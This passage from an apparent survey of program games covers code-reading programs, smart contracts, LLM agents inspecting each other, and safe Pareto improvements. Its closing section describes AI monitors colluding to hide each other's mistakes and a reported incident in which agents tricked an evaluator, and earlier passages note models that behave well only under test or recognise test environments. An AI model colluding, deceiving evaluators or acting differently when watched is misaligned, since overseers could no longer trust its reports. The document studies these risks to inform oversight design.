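### Length, time and the choice of opponents

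None of these experiments compared different caps on program length, so they can't test the theory of what such caps do. Their limits were also loose. Kimi-K2 could produce up to 3,500 tokens (fragments of words) per query in the population experiment, and Glass's strategies were at most 1,000 tokens long, while Tennenholtz's copy-check program takes 40 characters. Greater length brought no obvious advantage, as Pip's early exits show. A contest run through a prediction market set a tighter limit of 240 characters of JavaScript, which is still six times the length of the copy-check program.

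Time limits had a clearer effect. In 2013, the ten-second limit gave one entrant a way to disable simulators, and the larger programs included timers as protection.

Rankings in pools this small depend heavily on which other programs enter. Mirror beat Cooperation coalition by only 0.05 points. If Chivalry had not entered, Cooperation coalition would have won 54.9 to 52.2. Larger simulated populations, such as those of Duclaux and colleagues, don't remove this dependence when the researchers choose which programs can appear.

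All the agents in paired play also came from one model, so their shared training may have helped them settle on the same strategies more easily than agents from different companies would. Researchers could test for equilibrium more directly by fixing a cooperating pair of programs and paying people, or using strong current models, to find a reply that earns more.

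## What the theory implies for agents that are software

The organisers of the 2013 contest collected every program and ran it themselves. Each program could read its opponent's code, the code it read was certain to be the code that played, and nobody could change it after the deadline. Reading the code required nothing but time. The theory of code-reading programs assumes these four conditions, but ordinary software seldom meets all of them.

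Companies often keep their code secret, partly to protect trade secrets. Even when a player reveals code, it may not be the code that runs, because the player might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023, *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*).

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could show the copy-check program but run one that always defects. This earns 5 if the opponent doesn't notice and 1 if the opponent finds out before acting. If the switch goes unnoticed with probability s, the player expects 1 + 4s, which is more than the 3 from honest cooperation only if s is above one half. With these payoffs, verification therefore only has to catch fake code half the time to remove the gain from switching.

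### Smart contracts

The closest real counterpart to the programs in the theory is the smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together. Those computers all run the contract's code and check the result, so the owner can't show one program and run another. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) mentions that smart contracts could carry out transactions that depend on other people's contracts.

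On the Ethereum blockchain, a contract can look up another contract's code hash, a short value that is practically unique to that code. It can compare this with its own hash, so a copy-check program is easy to write. Users also pay a fee for each step of computation, up to a maximum, so no contract can run forever.

Identical code doesn't guarantee identical behavior. Many smart contracts are upgradeable, meaning they forward every request to a second contract whose address the owner can replace. That address is in the contract's stored data, not its code, so a copy-check program that compares only code would cooperate with a copy whose owner had redirected it to a defecting program. To avoid this, the program has to check the stored data too, or reject any contract that can be redirected.

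The theory also assumes that players submit their programs simultaneously, but contracts appear on a blockchain one after another. This would break the lotteries of Kalai and colleagues, which work only if the players' numbers stay hidden. Players can hide their numbers by publishing hashes of them first and revealing the numbers later, but they also need a deposit that a player forfeits by refusing to reveal a losing number.

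A smart contract also controls only what is on the blockchain. It can make a payment or withhold a deposit, but it can't make anyone deliver a parcel.

### AI agents built on large models

Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could describe language models that act on prompts written by people. The prompts are then the programs, and the model interprets them. This setup is close to the theory's if a neutral party runs one agreed model on both prompts, as in Glass's game.

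If each side runs its own agent, the program also includes the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) learned in training that determine the model's output. The agent's tools and saved notes matter too, since changing any of these can change what it does. A hash of the weights can show that two agents use the same model, but their owners may have given them opposite instructions. An agent that keeps notes can also change during use, without an update from its owner.

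Complete access might not help much either. Usually nobody can prove what a large neural network will do, so DUPOC would defect against it. Training one network to read another is also difficult. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, note that if two models read each other's weights, at least one has to take in a model at least as large as itself. Most successful models are far larger than their inputs. At two bytes per weight, reading a model with 100 billion weights means taking in 200 gigabytes.

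### Memory, code and computing time

A larger agent may be able to run a smaller one instead of reading it, but the smaller agent can't run the larger one. An agent with a trillion weights needs only about one percent more memory to hold a copy of an agent with 10 billion. If both agents use all their weights for each word they produce, the larger one can run the copy about 100 times with the compute it needs to run itself once.

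Two agents of equal size each have enough compute to run the other a few times. But if each simulates the other to decide what to do, as two grounded FairBots do, a chain of 100 runs would take a lot of compute for large models.

The three main kinds of size restrict different abilities. Memory determines how closely an agent can track its opponent during play, and the exponential size threshold for automata applies to memory. Code length, which here includes the weights, determines what an agent can contain from the start, such as a table of known opponents. A cap on code length that excludes a 40-character copy-check program is irrelevant to models that fill gigabytes. Computing time determines whether an agent can run its opponent or search for a proof, and it is probably the tightest limit for large models.

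A small program can still make its cooperation with a large one conditional by comparing hashes or by checking a proof that the other player supplies, if one exists.

### Partial information about the other program

In practice, an agent may be able to question another agent without seeing its weights, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues represent such partial knowledge with a transparency map. For each program a player might submit, the map gives a belief, which is a list of candidate programs with a probability for each. The opponent's program receives this belief as its input instead of the code. The result is an ordinary game between code-reading programs if the map always gives probability 1 to the actual program, and the base game if it gives the same belief for every program.

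Information about the opponent is useful only if it reveals something about how the opponent will act. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, there is another program that takes that action and looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game produce exactly the same outcomes as those of the base game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

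To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and one player switches to a lookalike that plays a best reply to the opponent's action. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it takes the same action. Because the original programs were in equilibrium, the switch can't raise the player's payoff. So each player must already have been playing a best reply in the base game.

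If a tester uses 1,000 questions to test a model, the owner can submit one that behaves well on all of them and defects on everything else. Tests deter this only if the model can't distinguish the real interaction from a test. Knowing which company made a model doesn't help if the company could just as easily have supplied one that defects.

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation depends on transparency. They used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program has a caution level. At a level of 0.8, a program cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least 80 percent to opponents that it would cooperate with if it knew their identity.

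The transparency level is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity removed by a clue drawn from the belief. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is three bits. At a transparency of 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, roughly as much as with three equally likely programs. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, for maps that tend to confuse programs that behave alike.

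| Caution level | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 |

At a caution level of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium led to mutual defection. Raising transparency to 0.48 made full cooperation an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. These results assume that the proofs needed in unsettled pairings are too long to find. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

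The thresholds depend heavily on how the programs use their beliefs. Each program receives the whole belief, and in these maps the most likely candidate is always the actual opponent, so a program that assumed it faced that candidate would always be right at any transparency above zero. The experiment therefore shows how cautious programs respond to blurred information, but doesn't establish how much information cooperation requires. Real clues would also sometimes point to the wrong program, which never happens in these maps.

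Partial information also removes some of DUPOC's protection. At a caution level of 0.8, a cautious version of DUPOC cooperates if it assigns 85 percent probability to programs that provably cooperate and 15 percent to a defector. If the opponent is the defector, the cautious version gets the worst payoff.

### Cooperating with similar programs

Two agents may know little about each other except how similar they are. For example, they may know that their owners used the same software to build them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that a single number measuring the difference between two programs can be enough for them to cooperate.

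In the simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and their program cooperates if the measured difference is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, the programs always cooperate.

Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so this player's program cooperates only if the error is at most 0.8, and the opponent's only if it is at most 0.9. The player defects 20 percent of the time and the opponent defects 10 percent of the time. In the example, defecting against a cooperator earns 4, so the player gains 1 point from each of their own defections and loses 3 from each of the opponent's. On average, the player gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so lowering the threshold leaves them worse off.

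With the usual payoff of 5, the same switch raises the player's average from 3 to 3.08, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The highest threshold that both programs can use in equilibrium is 2/3, at which each cooperates two thirds of the time and earns about 2.56. A more sensitive measure that counts the gap double makes full cooperation an equilibrium again. A player who lowers the threshold to 0.9 then earns only 2.94.

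With a suitable measure of difference, players can reach any payoffs they could produce by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least their threat point. The proof uses an artificial measure that is 0 for the expected pair of programs and 1 if either player deviates, so it works much like a copy-check program. More natural measures allow fewer outcomes, which makes it easier for players to settle on one. In symmetric games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues give conditions under which the best equilibria give both players equal payoffs. Roughly, a player who earned less than the other could submit a copy of the other's program and do better.

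They also trained neural networks to play a complicated version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives −5. When the networks learned only by responding to each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the networks first practised cooperating with copies of themselves and defecting against random networks. 26 of these runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the practice stage but became less cooperative when they trained against each other.

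*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies a different reason to cooperate with similar agents. An agent that considers changing its strategy treats the change as evidence that similar agents will change the same way. When agents have zero similarity, the equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. Exact copies must play the best strategy they could all share, which in the prisoner's dilemma is cooperation. This reasoning leads to mutual cooperation only if both agents use it. An opponent who reasons in the usual way could defect and earn 5, unless the agent notices that the opponent is different.

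### Paying to simulate the other player

When examining a program costs money, players may be tempted to skip it. If everyone cooperates, a player can save that money by trusting the opponent without checking, but then the opponent can profit by defecting. Rubinstein found the same problem with automaton states that serve only as a threat.

Kovařík and colleagues analyse this with a story about Alice, who has $100,000 and could let a company's AI invest it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. When Alice can't simulate the AI, she keeps her money in the bank. In a second version of the story, she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sealed test environment and learn what it will do.

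In the cooperative equilibrium, the company makes its AI defect 7 percent of the time. Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. Defecting therefore earns the company $150,000 one time in six, for an average of $25,000, the same as it earns by cooperating. Alice gains $16,250 on average whether she simulates or not. If simulation cost only $1,000, the company would defect only 1 percent of the time. Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because her rate has to keep the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the company's payoffs don't depend on what she spends on simulation.

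Kovařík and colleagues prove that if a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. The players may not reach it, however. Alice's game still has an equilibrium in which she expects the AI to defect and refuses to invest.

In other games, simulation does harm. Suppose two people are considering starting a business together, and the first would protect the profits with a password. If the second can simulate the first's choice of password with little effort, they can steal the money. The first person expects this and refuses to start the business, so both would be better off if simulation took too much effort to be worthwhile.

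The model assumes that a simulation reveals the exact action, including the result of any random choice. A language model that samples its words at random may act differently each time, so a single test run gives Alice weaker evidence. She also has to prevent the AI from recognising the test, which Kovařík and colleagues expect to become harder as AI agents become more capable.

### Revealing information on a condition

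The password example shows why a player may not want to be fully transparent. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2023 work on conditional disclosure, a program can avoid this problem by revealing private information only if the other program meets a condition.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The first country knows it has an 80 percent chance of winning, so it expects 70 from a war. The second thinks the chances are even, so it expects 40. Neither will accept less than it expects from fighting, and their demands add up to 110, so they go to war. If the second country knew the true odds, it would expect only 10 from a war, and both countries would rather divide the territory 80 to 20 than fight.

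The first country could prove its strength by showing its defences. But suppose this would also teach the second country how to attack them, which would give each country an even chance of winning. The second country could then insist on at least 40, leaving the first with at most 60. The first country does better by staying silent and fighting.

Conditional disclosure solves the problem. The first country's program reveals the defences only to a program whose code will check them, accept the division of 80 to 20 and then delete what it has learned. This may be easier to arrange between programs in a sealed environment than between human inspectors, who can't delete their memories. The code shown must still be the code that runs, and a mistake here would be very harmful.

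### Agents that insist on different outcomes

The folk theorems don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, and programs that aim for different ones may punish each other. Proof and simulation can let a program tolerate differences in how other programs are written, but they don't resolve disagreements about payoffs.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which two AI assistants have to agree on a time for their owners to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both owners get 0. If each owner believes that the other's assistant will probably give way to a firm demand, both submit programs that insist on their favorite slot, and the meeting doesn't take place. The assistants' ability to read each other's code doesn't prevent this, because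 the owners choose their programs before they see each other's.

Their remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It first works out what the two original programs would do against each other. If both players' programs propose the same improvement on that result, they carry it out. Otherwise, they act as the original programs would have. In the meeting example, both programs could propose slot 3 whenever their demands conflict. An owner loses nothing by adding this feature, provided the other side doesn't punish programs for being willing to renegotiate.

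This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no player worse off whatever they would otherwise have done, and sometimes makes at least one better off. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains why safety is useful by comparing a game of Chicken with a guaranteed payment of $5 to each player. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Whether the players should prefer the $5 depends on who would have swerved, and they may disagree about that.

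*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this disagreement by changing what each outcome leads to. In its version of Chicken, the second player has an extra action, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for them. But the players can commit in advance to using this action and to making payments between them. Each then announces "dare" or "swerve", and their commitments determine what happens.

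| Announcements | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player dares and the second swerves, for example, the second concedes and the first pays back 3. If both dare, a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. Every new payoff is halfway between the original payoff and 5, so the players' incentives do not change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will therefore make the same choices. If so, both can accept the new game even if each expects the other to swerve.

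The players still have to agree on one of the possible improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes and choosing an efficient one from the overlap. They show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player can guarantee themselves at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, without giving up the chance of a higher one. In the meeting example, the guarantee is 1 for each owner, which is more than 0 but less than the 2 they would expect from a coin toss between slots 1 and 2. In the prisoner's dilemma the guarantee doesn't help, because being exploited is an efficient outcome with a payoff of 0.

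Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and the gains larger. It also tended to make choosing among improvements harder, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other. The method needs binding commitments, although *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify only afterwards.

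### When cooperation harms other people

Cooperation between agents can harm other people. For example, two sellers' pricing programs that cooperate may keep prices high for every customer.

The same problem arises when people use one AI agent to check another. Suppose two agents each earn a reward for reporting the other's mistakes, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation keeps the mistakes hidden. Duclaux and colleagues warn that such collusion could undermine methods that rely on agents to criticise or supervise each other. They cite reports of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

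For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something the designer of such a system should control. Their theorem on undetectable deviations suggests how. If an agent can't tell whether the other is the kind that reports, it can't make its own silence depend on that, and in a single interaction both do better to report. The people in charge can still inspect both agents, as long as they don't tell either agent what they learn. Hiding this information is hardest when an agent checks a copy of itself, because each already knows a lot about how the other will behave.
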